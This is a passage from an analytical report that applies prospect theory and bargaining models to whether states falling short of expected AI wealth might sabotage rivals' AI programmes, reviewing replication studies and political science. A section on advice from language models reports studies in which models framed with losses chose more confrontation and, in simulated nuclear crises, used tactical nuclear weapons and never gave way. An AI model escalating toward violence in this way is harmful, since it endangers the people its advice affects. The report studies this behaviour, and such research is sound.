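When $100 is at stake, someone who had counted on winning is eager to take the gamble, while someone who had planned for the choice is eager to avoid it. When $500,000 is at stake, all three would pay about as much to avoid the gamble as a person with no reference point, who would pay about $134,000. The person in the top row most closely resembles the disappointed leaders, and she is about as cautious as the others when half her wealth is at stake.

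Kőszegi and Rabin built some of this into the example by choosing formulas that make feelings of gain and loss dominate for small sums and ordinary wealth dominate for large ones. But the pattern fits what economists find when they estimate how cautious people are from their real choices. Estimates from small choices, such as which insurance deductible to take, are implausibly high, while those from large choices, such as how long to stay unemployed, are far more moderate.

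The gamble between 50 and 10 is surely large for the state. If its leaders valued income as this person does, they would value the gamble the same as a sure 22.4, which is less than the 30 they would get without gambling. Disappointment would have to outweigh that difference as well. Tversky and Kahneman's formula can't show this because it leaves out ordinary wealth. Under both models, a shortfall could lead to small acts of sabotage, but Kőszegi and Rabin's gives even less reason to expect a major war.

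This argument assumes that each further unit is worth less to a government than the last. That is reasonable for consumption but may not hold for power. If the richest state gets to set the rules for everyone else, the last few units could be worth more than all the others.

### How solid the evidence is

Diminishing sensitivity is what makes the gamble attractive in the example, so the most important finding here is the reflection effect, the switch from avoiding risk when facing gains to gambling when facing likely losses. Of the main results behind prospect theory, it has had the weakest support in replications.

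*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, 2020) reports the largest replication, in which an international team put 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 20 original questions from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Sixteen of the 17 gave a comparable result, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions came out as they had in 1979, which is excellent by the standards of psychology. But 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals, and the reflection effect replicated 73% of the time across all questions and countries. The other five effects in the original paper replicated in every country.

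One of the reflection comparisons held in only 16% of countries. Ruggeri's team points out that people were indifferent between the options in both versions of that question, so they may have had no preference to reverse. That is plausible, and all 13 comparisons held among participants the team recruited directly rather than through paid panels. Still, the effect seems to depend a good deal on the question and on who answers it.

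Other results also suggest that facing a loss often fails to make people gamble. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a preregistered replication, found that 84% of people chose the safe option with gains and only 56% with losses. That is a large difference in the expected direction, but more than half of the people facing a loss still chose safety. *How does decision-making change during challenging times* found that the reflection effect largely disappeared in choices made during very uncertain historical periods, with participants preferring certainty. The nationality and age of the sample may explain part of this. If uncertain times do make people prefer certainty, though, disappointment is unlikely to make them gamble during a crisis over AI.

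A successful replication also leaves open whether prospect theory is the right explanation. Springer Nature Communities' *The Limited Value of Replicating Classic Patterns of Prospect Theory* makes this objection to Ruggeri's paper, since several rival theories predict the same answers to the 1979 questions. It gives an example in which prospect theory fails. People choose between two lotteries that share an 80% chance of $110 and differ only in the rest, and most prefer the riskier one. If the shared prize drops to $96, the theory implies that nobody should switch, but most people prefer the safer one. The objection is fair, but the claim about AI requires only that people take more risks when they are below their reference point, for whatever reason.

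The more prominent dispute is about loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This is a little below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this average with two earlier, smaller meta-analyses. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of lotteries. Neumann and Böckenholt estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on their model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands.

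A lower loss-aversion coefficient doesn't change what the disappointed leaders choose, but it does affect the leaders who measure from 20. At 1.31 they would want a 59% chance of success before acting, compared with 67% at 2.25, again leaving out probability weighting. So if loss aversion is weak, contented states are less cautious than the theory suggests, and disappointment makes less difference to whether a state gambles.

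Averages also hide the gain-seeking people who complicated the tests of expectations. Wang, Camerer, Chapman and other co-authors (2024) surveyed 3,000 people in representative samples of the United States population, using real incentives. About half would accept gambles that included a possible loss and had a negative expected value, although experts had predicted that 70–90% of people would be loss averse. A leader with such preferences might take the state's gamble without having been disappointed.

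The critics also doubt that loss aversion explains much of what economists attribute to it. David Gal and Derek Rucker reran the classic experiment in which people demand more money to sell a mug than others would pay for one. According to Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened*, they told the owners they would take the mug away and asked how much the owners would pay to keep it. If losing a mug mattered more than gaining one, owners should have offered more than non-owners would pay to buy it, but the two groups offered about the same. A later study by another group had a similar result.

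Gal had already proposed a simpler explanation, inertia. In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* (2006), he asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in either Denver or Philadelphia and say whether they would swap it for one from the other city. More than 85% chose to keep their coin, although nobody could sensibly feel a loss in swapping one quarter for another. He argues that people stay as they are unless they have a reason to change.

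Eric Johnson, a decision scientist at Columbia University, thinks the critics need a different explanation for every experiment, and that loss aversion explains all the experiments more simply. He cited the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, then a working paper. Gal replied that averaging many different effects can't show they have the same cause. Kahneman himself told Social Science Space that loss aversion doesn't appear in every context and is probably impossible to falsify, and defended it as useful rather than true.

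Inertia may be the more serious problem for the claim about AI. In the laboratory, people must choose between a sure loss and a gamble, and neither happens by default. A government that falls behind can do nothing and let the shortfall happen, whereas sabotage requires a plan, a budget and someone willing to sign the order. If people lean towards leaving things as they are, disappointed leaders need a larger advantage than the 2.5 points by which the gamble beat doing nothing.

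## From individual choices to the decisions of states

So far this report has treated a state's disappointed leaders as one person facing one choice. A real decision to sabotage a rival's AI programme would involve ministers, generals, intelligence chiefs and lawyers, who want different things and may have expected their country to get different shares of the wealth from AI. Political scientists faced this problem as soon as they applied prospect theory to war, and more than thirty years later they still disagree about how serious it is.

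### How the theory reached the study of war

The political scientists Robert Jervis and Jack Levy both wrote about prospect theory in 1992. Jervis suggested that a leader in a crisis might order a preemptive strike where, under the standard model, he would cut his losses. Both contributed to Farnham, Levy and colleagues' *The impact of prospect theory on international relations theory*, which applied the theory to three cases: Franklin Roosevelt during the Munich crisis of 1938, Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980, and Soviet policy towards Syria in 1966–67. The cases generally supported the theory.

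*Beklenti Teorisinin Dış Politikadaki Uygulamaları Üzerine Bir Değerlendirme* (Öztürk, 2021), a Turkish review of this literature, describes two of these studies. Barbara Farnham found that Roosevelt stayed out of the Munich crisis until 22 September 1938, while he doubted that war would come. Over the following week he came to expect a war and to see it as a loss for the United States, and he decided to intervene. Rose McDermott argued that Carter was already facing losses when he chose the rescue, because the hostages were still captive, his prestige was falling and his re-election campaign was going badly. He took the riskiest option he had, which was also the one that promised to restore the previous situation.

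Öztürk points out that most early studies took the status quo as the reference point. Later scholars combined prospect theory with other theories of foreign policy, partly to allow for other reference points. Jeffrey Taliaferro's balance-of-risk theory comes closest to the claim about AI, because in his theory, leaders measure outcomes against the power and prestige they expect their state to have.

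Psychologists often say that people are biased towards the status quo. In *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), Levy says he thinks the bias is towards the reference point, whatever that is. The bias therefore helps to keep things as they are when leaders measure from the status quo, but pushes them to change things when they measure from something better than they have.

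Levy also lists the theory's implications for states. Leaders would take more risks to keep a position than to improve it. They would be slow to accept a loss and quick to get used to a gain, so they would take excessive risks both to recover what they have lost and to defend what they have just won. In AI, the leading state could therefore be as prone to excessive risks as the state behind it.

### No safe option

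Levy thought that the laboratory findings had held up well, but he had doubts about applying them outside the laboratory. Participants in experiments usually choose between a certain outcome and a gamble whose odds they are told. Political leaders usually choose between two gambles, because doing nothing is also risky, and they have to guess the odds.

In the earlier example, leaders who had expected 50 could have a certain 30 by doing nothing, or an even chance of 50 or 10 through sabotage. Without probability weighting, they preferred sabotage by about 2.5 points. But no government can be certain what a rival's lead will do to its income in ten years. If doing nothing meant an even chance of 40 or 20, the advantage of sabotage would shrink to about 2.1 points. If it meant an even chance of 50 or 10, sabotage would have no advantage, and any further drawback would be enough to stop the leaders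 from choosing it.

It also changes the choice of the contented leaders, who measure from the 20 they hold. They refused sabotage because waiting offered a certain gain. Suppose that waiting meant an even chance of 60 or 0, because the rival might share its wealth or might use its lead to crush them. Sabotage, which leads to 50 or 10, would then be less risky. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, sabotage is worth 1.4 to these leaders and waiting is worth −2.9, so they would attack out of caution. The disappointed leaders would attack too, so an observer who saw only the attack couldn't tell which kind of leader had ordered it.

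Levy also objects that each participant's payoff in the experiments depends only on her own choice and on chance. The result of sabotage also depends on what the rival does next. Prospect theory has no equivalent of game theory for analyzing such interactions, though psychologists have found that negotiators tend to count their own concessions as losses and so make too few of them.

### Arguing in a circle

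The hardest problem is finding out what a government's reference point was. Levy's example is Saddam Hussein, who stood firm against American and United Nations threats after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Perhaps he already thought of Kuwait as his, so withdrawing looked like a loss and he took a great risk to avoid it. Or perhaps his reference point was still Iraq's position before the invasion, which he found unacceptable enough to risk a war. Either reference point could explain why he stood firm.

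Levy concludes that if analysts can't identify the reference point independently of the behaviour, they can't test the theory and it explains nothing. For example, they can't infer from Hussein's great risk that he felt he was losing and then use that feeling to explain the risk, because the same argument would fit any gamble by anyone.

The claim about AI is especially vulnerable to this problem. An income of 150 was a loss relative to three of the four reference points in the earlier table (the forecast, the public target and the rival's income). If the imaginary government sabotaged its rival, an analyst could pick any of those three and report that prospect theory had been right. If it did nothing, the analyst could say its leaders had used the status quo as their reference point.

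To avoid this, the evidence about the reference point has to come from before the decision, and preferably from before the leaders knew that they were falling behind. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- **Internal forecasts.** A finance ministry's projections would show what figure the government had in mind, and successive versions would show whether it had begun to adapt.
- **Budgets.** A government that had already committed AI revenue to pensions or warships was relying on its forecast, and not merely aware of it. Budgets are also expensive to fake.
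- **Private documents written before the decision.** Minutes, diaries and diplomatic cables can show what leaders compared their prospects with when they had no attack to justify.

Speeches are much weaker evidence. Levy points out that politicians try to influence how their colleagues see a problem, so they may choose a frame to support a policy they already prefer. A minister who already wants to attack a rival's data centres has a reason to describe the rival's lead as theft of the nation's future. Eldar Shafir, a psychologist who contributed to Farnham's volume, warned that it can be hard to separate the choice of a frame from the choice of the option it supports.

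Researchers working out a government's reference point should read only material from before the decision, ideally without knowing what the government did next. They should also choose cases where a government fell short of what it expected, whether or not it then attacked. Otherwise they will miss the governments that were badly disappointed and did nothing, which are the cases that could prove the theory wrong.

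Levy had earlier argued that anyone who explains a case with prospect theory should also show that it explains the case better than an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. By 1997 he thought historical evidence would rarely be good enough to settle the question, and he wanted to leave it to experimenters. The evidence on AI is even thinner, because the minutes and internal forecasts of today's governments will mostly stay secret for decades. Outsiders have to rely on budgets and published plans, and can draw only modest conclusions from them.

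### What counts as a risky choice

With good evidence of the reference point, an analyst still has to show that the leaders took more risk than they otherwise would have. O'Neill (1998) argues in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that scholars of war have usually been unable to say what taking more risk means.

Economists call someone risk-neutral if she is indifferent between a gamble and its average payoff. This definition works for money, where the average of $0 and $200 is $100, but it requires a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, which O'Neill calls an interval scale. Wars and treaties have no such scale. Some theorists have placed defeat, peace and victory at equal distances and calculated risk attitudes from that spacing. O'Neill replies that the analyst could just as well split defeat into three kinds, which would move the middle of the scale and might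 reclassify a cautious leader as reckless.

Even with a proper scale, whether someone looks like a risk-taker can depend on which scale the analyst uses. In O'Neill's example, someone invests $10,000 for ten years and will spend the proceeds on a holiday. The value she places on an interest rate rises in proportion to the rate raised to the power of 1.5. Offered a certain 10% or an even chance of 5% or 15%, she takes the gamble, so she looks like a risk-taker. In money, the same gamble pays about $16,300 or $40,500, and she would rather have the average of $28,400 for certain, so the same preferences make her look cautious.

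The imaginary country avoids this problem because its leaders care only about income. Real governments also want security, prestige and a say in the world's rules, and there is no agreed way to combine these into a single value. Levy writes that after a loss, leaders take risks that are "excessive" by the standard of expected value. O'Neill objects that territory, reputation and domestic support have no combined expected value.

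He also suspects that scholars use hindsight to decide which choices were risky. They were more likely to analyse Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs, which failed, than his blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis, which worked. Scholars looking for reckless AI policies would probably make the same mistake and find mostly the ones that went wrong.

O'Neill thinks comparisons are still possible despite these problems. An analyst can say that one leader was more willing to take risks than another who faced a similar choice, or than the same leader was a month earlier. On this reading, Farnham showed that Roosevelt became more willing to take risks, but not that he was risk-seeking. Stated as a comparison, the claim about AI is that a state falling short of its expectations will accept worse odds than a similar state that expected no more than it is getting.

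He also offers a definition of risk-seeking that needs no scale. Someone chooses between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of winning both a car and a boat or neither, and the second gives an even chance of winning only the car or only the boat. Each item is equally likely in both gambles, so a person who prefers the first is seeking risk. Combined with a theory of choice by the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, this definition yields the familiar prediction that people are cautious about gains and take risks over losses. The definition would suit decisions about AI, where leaders want both wealth and security. A plan to cripple a rival's programme could deliver both or lose both, while a deal might achieve one at the expense of the other.

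### Leaders, groups and publics

Levy accepts that a theory of individual choice may do well for Hussein's Iraq, Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, where one man dominated decisions. Elsewhere he rejects the idea that a state has a reference point of its own. Its officials have reference points, and politics somehow turns their preferences into a policy. If a finance ministry had already spent the AI revenue it expected, its officials might feel a shortfall strongly, while officials in the foreign ministry hardly noticed.

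A group's decision can also differ from the average of its members' views. Early research suggested that groups take more risk than their members would alone, but later research found that discussion can push a group towards either more risk or more caution. Shafir suggested that groups might settle on mixed frames that contain both gains and losses. This would affect whether states gamble, because in the earlier example, leaders who gave equal weight to the 50 they expected and the 20 they held refused to gamble.

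Some scholars think it is a mistake to apply findings about individuals to states. Robert Powell, a theorist of war and bargaining, objected that the actors in most theories of international relations are aggregates, not individuals. Janice Stein answered that states can't think or estimate probabilities, and only their leaders can. Davis (2022), in *Better than a bet*, replies that Powell's objection applies just as much to theories of rational choice, and thinks the useful question is how far circumstances determine what a government does, whatever its leaders are like.

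Davis's example of strong competitive pressure is Europe between about 1450 and 1550. Cannon became able to break castle walls, many small states disappeared, and the survivors had behaved as if they were calculating correctly. When survival is not at stake, he expects leaders' psychology to matter more. By this reasoning, disappointment should have most influence on states that feel safe. If AI came to threaten states as cannon once did, grievance would influence their leaders less. But this kind of competition works by eliminating states that misjudge, so it can't stop a government from misjudging once, and one misjudgement could start a war.

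Some direct evidence comes from a 2018 study in which Lior Sheffer and co-authors gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel a set of decision tasks and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to the usual errors. The wording of a risky choice strongly affected what they chose, so there is little reason to think that political experience stops people from choosing as prospect theory predicts. They were also more attached than citizens to whichever policy was presented as the status quo, and more inclined to continue a project that had already cost a lot. In the case of AI, attachment to the status quo favours doing nothing about a shortfall, while reluctance to abandon a costly project would make a covert campaign hard to stop once it had begun.

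Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne compared groups with individuals in three large experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They studied tendencies that might make foreign policy more aggressive, including taking risks to avoid losses. Groups were as biased as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups that decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. This is the best available answer to Powell, and it counts against Shafir's hope that group members would moderate each other. However, experimenters give a group its frame along with the problem, whereas ministers arrive with their own frames and may spend the meeting arguing about which one is right.

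Public opinion can also make a state's decisions loss-averse. Levy suggests that voters punish leaders for failures more than they reward them for successes. If so, even a leader who isn't loss-averse would act as if he were. Miroslav Nincic argued in 1997 that Americans support military intervention more readily when it is meant to prevent a loss than to secure a gain.

It is less clear how far this depends on wording. In the best-known test, people choose between public health programmes described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) reports David Mandel's finding that the effect of the description largely disappears after allowing for how people interpret the numbers. Payne also cites an experiment across seven European countries in which participants were more cautious about a health problem than about an equivalent problem involving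 a bomb. The subject of a decision seems to matter as well as whether it involves a gain or a loss.

### Advice from language models

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, reviewed those findings because he wanted to know whether large language models behave the same way. The models learned from text that people wrote, and officials may soon ask them, if they don't already, what to do about a rival's lead.

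He tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each model faced seven scenarios in a gain version and a loss version, 25 times apiece. Every scenario offered half a point for certain, an even chance of one point, or a one-in-four chance of two points, so all three options had the same average payoff. In a crisis over occupied islands, for example, the options were to negotiate, match the rival's forces or launch a decisive attack. The table shows the combined choices of all five models.

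| Scenario | Middle option: loss version | Middle option: gain version | Riskiest option: loss version | Riskiest option: gain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied islands | 75.0% | 45.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Border dispute | 74.8% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Border dispute, in French | 68.8% | 56.7% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Trade route | 12.0% | 17.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Championship game | 6.4% | 10.4% | 85.6% | 0.8% |

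In the two English-language territorial disputes, the loss version made the models much more likely to confront the rival. Yet across all the geopolitical scenarios in English, they chose the most escalatory option only once in more than 700 decisions. Payne thinks that the language of diplomacy prompts the models to behave like responsible statesmen. In the sport scenarios, they nearly always chose an all-out attack for a team that was behind. In the career scenarios, the loss version made them more cautious.

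The trade scenario is the most relevant to AI wealth because it concerns income, not territory. The loss version didn't increase risk-taking in that scenario. Risk-taking was slightly lower, mostly because of Gemini, the weakest model in the test. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that a model might treat a shortfall in AI revenue as a matter for negotiation, unless the person asking described it as a threat to sovereignty.

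The experiment has problems that O'Neill would recognize. The options were equal only in points of territory, but an attack also brings casualties and the danger of a wider war, which the models often mentioned when they rejected it. The near-absence of escalation may therefore be weak evidence of their attitude to risk. The two versions also differed in more than gain and loss. In the sports scenario, the team was 15 points behind in one version and level in the other. In the territorial scenarios, the loss version described defending the country's own land, while the gain version described an opportunity to take more. The models may treat defence as justifying more than opportunism does, as most people do.

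Payne's later work is less reassuring about escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three models, two of them newer than any in the 2025 study, play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. They used tactical nuclear weapons in most of the games, and none of them ever chose to give way. A single decision with negotiation as an option may not show how a model will behave after an opponent responds to its first move. Levy found the same gap in prospect theory.

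If officials do consult these systems, a minister who feels cheated of an expected share will probably describe the situation as a loss, and the model may then recommend a riskier response than it would have offered a calmer colleague. He might take this as independent confirmation of his view. Asking several models wouldn't necessarily help, since all five leaned the same way over the islands and the border.

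Officials could frame the question as a gain and then as a loss, and see whether the answer changes. They could also remove the story, as Payne did when he gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation. The models almost always said the options were equally good under either framing. That consistency is less impressive because o3's reasoning treated value as linear, which rules out diminishing sensitivity. When Payne made the models choose, they took the certain half-point every time.

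## Bargaining between two states that each expect the larger share

A disappointed government may prefer gambling to accepting its shortfall, but its rival can offer it a better deal. Preventive action becomes hard to avoid only when no deal would satisfy both states. Showing when that happens requires a model with two states.

### Why a deal should always exist

Political scientists usually start from the bargaining model in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight at all. Suppose two states are dividing 100 units of gains from AI. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses 10 units in the war. Fighting is so worth 40 units to each on average, and any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both than fighting.

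Let p be state A's chance of winning a war, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB, which is called the bargaining range. If A had a 70% chance of winning and war cost each side 10% of the prize, the range would run from 60% to 80%. A stronger state gets a better deal, but there is still a deal that both sides prefer to war, because war destroys something they could have divided.

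The result depends on the assumptions that there is a true probability that each side would win, that the prize can be divided finely, and that neither state likes risk for its own sake. Fearon defends the third assumption by comparing a leader who seeks risk to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that many leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception. Prospect theory challenges this assumption because a government below its reference point may seek risk without being a compulsive gambler.

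### Two ordinary obstacles

Even without any psychology, Fearon thinks there are two main ways for states to miss a deal that both would prefer.

Private information can prevent a deal. If each state in the example is sure it would win, each values war at 90, and no split of 100 gives both of them 90. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and showing its real strength may weaken it. Fearon's example is Japan in 1904, which couldn't convince Russia of its army's quality without revealing how it planned to win. A state with a secret lead in AI might face the same difficulty.

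A commitment problem can also prevent a bargain, because a state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. Suppose the gains from AI are worth 1 unit a year, and each year's gains count for 90% as much as the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 units. State B would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance after State A's next breakthrough. War costs B 1 unit.

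- If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.
- If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole year's gains, worth 1. From next year A will leave it only 0.1 a year, just enough to stop it fighting, and that is worth 0.9 today. The total is 1.9.

So B attacks. Fearon's general condition for an attack is d × p2 − p1 > cB(1 − d)², where p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning now and later, and d is the weight on next year. A would promise B more, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. He cites the war over Kuwait, in which the United States worried less about Iraqi invasion than about Iraq's future leverage over oil.

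All of this depends on how far and how fast power shifts, not on what B had expected to get from AI. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power, which is another reason to think a sudden AI breakthrough is more dangerous than a gradual lead.

Movsisyan (2021), in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, combines this problem with experimental findings about losses. Fearon concluded in 1996 that a state bargaining over a source of power, such as strategic territory, might hand it over in small pieces until nothing was left. Movsisyan finds this implausible, since even minor territory is hard to take without force. In her model, a state that expects to lose power becomes more willing to take risks and gives more weight to the future, and the outcomes differ substantially from Fearon's. But the loss in her theory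 is the power a state is about to give up, so the theory doesn't require the state to have expected more.

### Prospect theory in the bargaining model

A working paper by Maresca (2025), *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, comes closer to the claim about AI. It keeps Fearon's game but lets each state judge its share against a reference point r, which here is the share it expected. The value of a share x is:

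- (x − r)^α if x is at least r
- −λ(r − x)^β if x is less than r

The exponents α and β set how quickly sensitivity fades for gains and losses, and λ is loss aversion. Each state also replaces probabilities with decision weights, using w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ). A smaller δ means more distortion. For a state with a probability p of winning, war is then worth

W = w(p)(1 − r)^α − λ × w(1 − p) × r^β − c

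The first term is the gain from winning everything, the second is the loss from getting nothing, and c is the cost of fighting.

A state's indifference point is the share it values exactly as much as war, so it is the smallest share the state will accept. If the value of war, W, is negative, as it usually is for a state with high expectations, this share is r − (−W/λ)^(1/β). If W is positive, it is r + W^(1/α). A peaceful deal exists if the two states' indifference points add up to no more than 100%.

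The effect of each bias is easiest to see when both states expect the whole prize, because any compromise is then a loss to both. Loss aversion alone narrows the range of compromises both would accept. It multiplies the sure loss from a compromise and the possible loss from war, but not the cost of fighting, so that cost matters less. A state with probability p of winning, fighting cost c and loss aversion λ will accept no less than p − c/λ. With even odds, a cost of 0.1 and λ at 2.25, the range shrinks from 40–60% of the prize to about 46–54%. Because c/λ is always above zero, the range never closes.

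Diminishing sensitivity can eliminate the range of deals that both states prefer to war, because both may prefer an even chance of losing everything to a certain loss of half. Probability weighting can also eliminate it, because leaders underweight a 50% chance of defeat. Maresca proves that when each side expects to get everything, even a slight bias of either kind leaves no such deal, provided that war costs little enough. In Fearon's model, by contrast, any positive cost of war leaves room for a deal.

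We can't learn much about real wars from a proof that allows any cost, however small. Some of Maresca's illustrations use strong biases, such as an exponent of 0.45. The more persuasive one uses mild biases (an exponent of 0.83, loss aversion of 1.5 and a weighting parameter of 0.85) and a cost of 0.1. In that example, the states can't reach a deal when A's chance of winning is between about a third and two thirds. With stronger biases and a cost of 0.3, they can settle if A has a 10% chance of winning but not if it has a 40% chance. In these examples, war comes when the weaker side is catching up rather than when it is far behind.

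Maresca also shows that if any two of the three biases become extreme, each state's minimum acceptable share moves towards the share it expected. If those expectations add up to more than 100%, the range of possible agreements must eventually close. Bargaining can also fail when the expectations are compatible. In one of the paper's cases, A expects nothing and B expects 90%, yet for some odds they can't agree, because A could do better by force than by accepting the most B would allow. That failure depends on an exponent of 0.55. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, even odds and a cost of 0.1, the same two states could agree on any share for A between 29% and 47%.

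### Dividing the gains from AI

The table applies Maresca's formulas to two states with an even chance of winning a war over the gains from AI. It uses exponents of 0.88, loss aversion of 2.25 and a weighting parameter of 0.65, which gives an even chance a weight of about 0.44. The entries are the percentage shares for state A that both states prefer to war. The top row gives Fearon's result for states with no reference point.

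| Share each state expects | Cost of 0.05 | Cost of 0.1 | Cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference point | 45–55 | 40–60 | 30–70 |
| Nothing | 34–66 | 29–71 | 20–80 |
| 50% | 38–62 | 36–64 | 32–68 |
| 60% | 43–57 | 40–60 | 36–64 |
| 70% | 47–53 | 45–55 | 40–60 |
| 80% | No deal | 49–51 | 44–56 |
| 90% | No deal | No deal | 48–52 |
| 100% | No deal | No deal | No deal |

Two states that measure gains and losses from the present, and so expect no gains, have more room to agree than the states in Fearon's model. Modest overexpectation does little harm. Even when each state expects 60%, which they can't both get, the bargaining range at a cost of 0.1 is about as wide as in his model.

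At that cost, no deal exists once each state expects more than about 83% of the gains. A lower cost of conflict reduces this threshold, to about 77% at a cost of 0.05, but never below about 72%, because under that level both states would prefer an even split to a war that cost nothing. So these two states' expectations would have to add up to at least 144% of the gains before expectations alone could make them fight.

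High expectations on one side aren't enough to rule out a deal. If A expects everything and B expects half, they can still agree on 56–64% for A at a cost of 0.1. The range closes only if B expects more than about two thirds. A benefits from its high expectations, so a state may want its rival to think it expects a great deal. If both governments talk up their prospects and come to believe what they are saying, they could eliminate a deal that was possible at the start.

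The costs are measured in felt value, which can be converted into shares of the prize. To leaders who expected 80% and got half, a cost of 0.1 is about as painful as losing another 4% of the prize. If both sides expect 80%, no deal exists only if war costs each of them less than a further 3% of the prize. The limit rises to about 7% if both expect 90%, and to about 11% if both expect the whole prize. As in the single-state example, a covert operation could easily cost less than these limits, but a nuclear war almost certainly wouldn't.

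Unfortunately, these are shares of the prize, and AI could make the prize enormous. Fearon notes that his cost terms measure the cost of war relative to what the winner stands to gain. In the earlier example, AI raised world income from 100 to 1,000, a gain of 900. Eleven per cent of that gain is about 100, as much as the whole world earned before AI. Leaders who counted on the full gain might think even a terrible war worth fighting. But this assumes that the gains would survive the fighting and that leaders care about the last unit of wealth as much as the first, and neither seems likely in a nuclear war.

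### Expectations as an aggravating factor

Expectations can also do damage without closing the range. Fearon suggests that private information may be harder to overcome when the range is small. In his model, at a cost of 0.1, each state has to think it has more than a 60% chance of winning before no deal is possible. In Maresca's, the figure depends on what they had expected from AI:

- about 71% if each expected 60% of the gains
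- about 61% if each expected 70%
- about 52% if each expected 80%

In the last case, slight overconfidence on both sides is enough to rule out a peaceful settlement, and so is an advantage to attacking first. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, and each state expected 80% of the gains, each would need at least 51.5% to hold back, and they cannot both get that much. The states in Fearon's model could still settle anywhere between 45% and 55%.

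For AI this is probably the more realistic danger. If two states each counted on 80% of the gains, there would still be deals both could accept, but the range would be only two percentage points wide, and they would have to find it while hiding their capabilities from each other.

Maresca goes further, arguing that removing private information cannot prevent conflict that follows from the states' preferences. This is true by definition when the bargaining range is empty. If the range is only narrow, better information helps more than usual, because a small error by either state could start a war. Changing what the states expect would work in both cases.

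### When loss aversion makes a state give way

Loss aversion has the opposite effect in an older model. Shalev (1997), in *Loss Aversion and Bargaining*, studied two people who must agree on a division and get a fixed, poor outcome if they don't. The more loss-averse bargainer ends up with less. When the two divide a prize that each values in proportion to its size, player 1 gets

(1 + λ2) / (2 + λ1 + λ2)

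In this formula λ is zero for someone who isn't loss-averse, so Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 corresponds to λ = 1.25. Two equally loss-averse players split the prize evenly. If player 1 has λ = 1.25 and player 2 isn't loss-averse, player 1 gets only 31%. She has come to expect a deal, so a breakdown would feel like a loss, and she concedes more to avoid it.

When talks fail, the state faces a certain bad outcome in Shalev's model, but in Maresca's it faces a gamble that might deliver everything it had expected. A state with no good way to hurt its rival's AI programme is closer to Shalev's bargainer, and disappointment should make it settle. A state with a promising cyberattack is closer to Maresca's. If that is right, whether a shortfall leads to concessions or to sabotage depends partly on what weapons the state has.

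Shalev also treats expectations as a product of bargaining. He looks for a pair of reference points at which each player gets what she expected and neither could gain by shifting the other's reference point. Only one pair meets both conditions. He assumes that people can influence each other's expectations but can't deceive themselves, and in his model a player never gains by raising her opponent's hopes above a level that would come true. A government negotiating over AI therefore has good reason to talk down its rival's prospects. But if it tells its own public that it will win, it may raise its own reference point too, a possibility Shalev rules out.

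He cites experiments by Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale in which bargainers were more likely to agree when outcomes were framed as gains rather than losses. This fits Maresca's result better than Shalev's, though the participants were dividing small stakes and could not use force.

### Deterrence

States also threaten each other, and a threat works only if the target prefers peace to attacking and being punished. A disappointed state already sees peace as a loss, so it should be harder to deter. In *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, Berejikian (2002) reworked three standard deterrence games using prospect theory and found causes of deterrence failure that run counter to the usual understanding.

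The rule that leaders facing losses take risks is too simple, however. Carlson and Dacey (2006), in *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo*, modelled a challenger whose position is getting worse and who doesn't know how the defender will respond to a threat. They examined two common claims about how challengers behave when the status quo is good for them and when it is bad. Both claims hold only under certain conditions, and in some circumstances both are false. Whether they hold depends on how the status quo compares with the game's other payoffs.

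Suppose a state holds 50% of the gains from AI, and challenging its rival offers an even chance of 80% or 20%. By Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the state prefers the challenge if it had expected 80%. If it had expected 55%, it still faces a loss but prefers to stay put (a value of −9.3, against −17.2 for the challenge), because it has only 5 points to recover and could lose another 30.

A declining status quo also makes a challenge more attractive to leaders with no reference point. If their state's share falls from 50% to 40%, the chance of success they need to justify a challenge falls from one in two to one in three. Their greater willingness to challenge would therefore not be evidence of disappointment.

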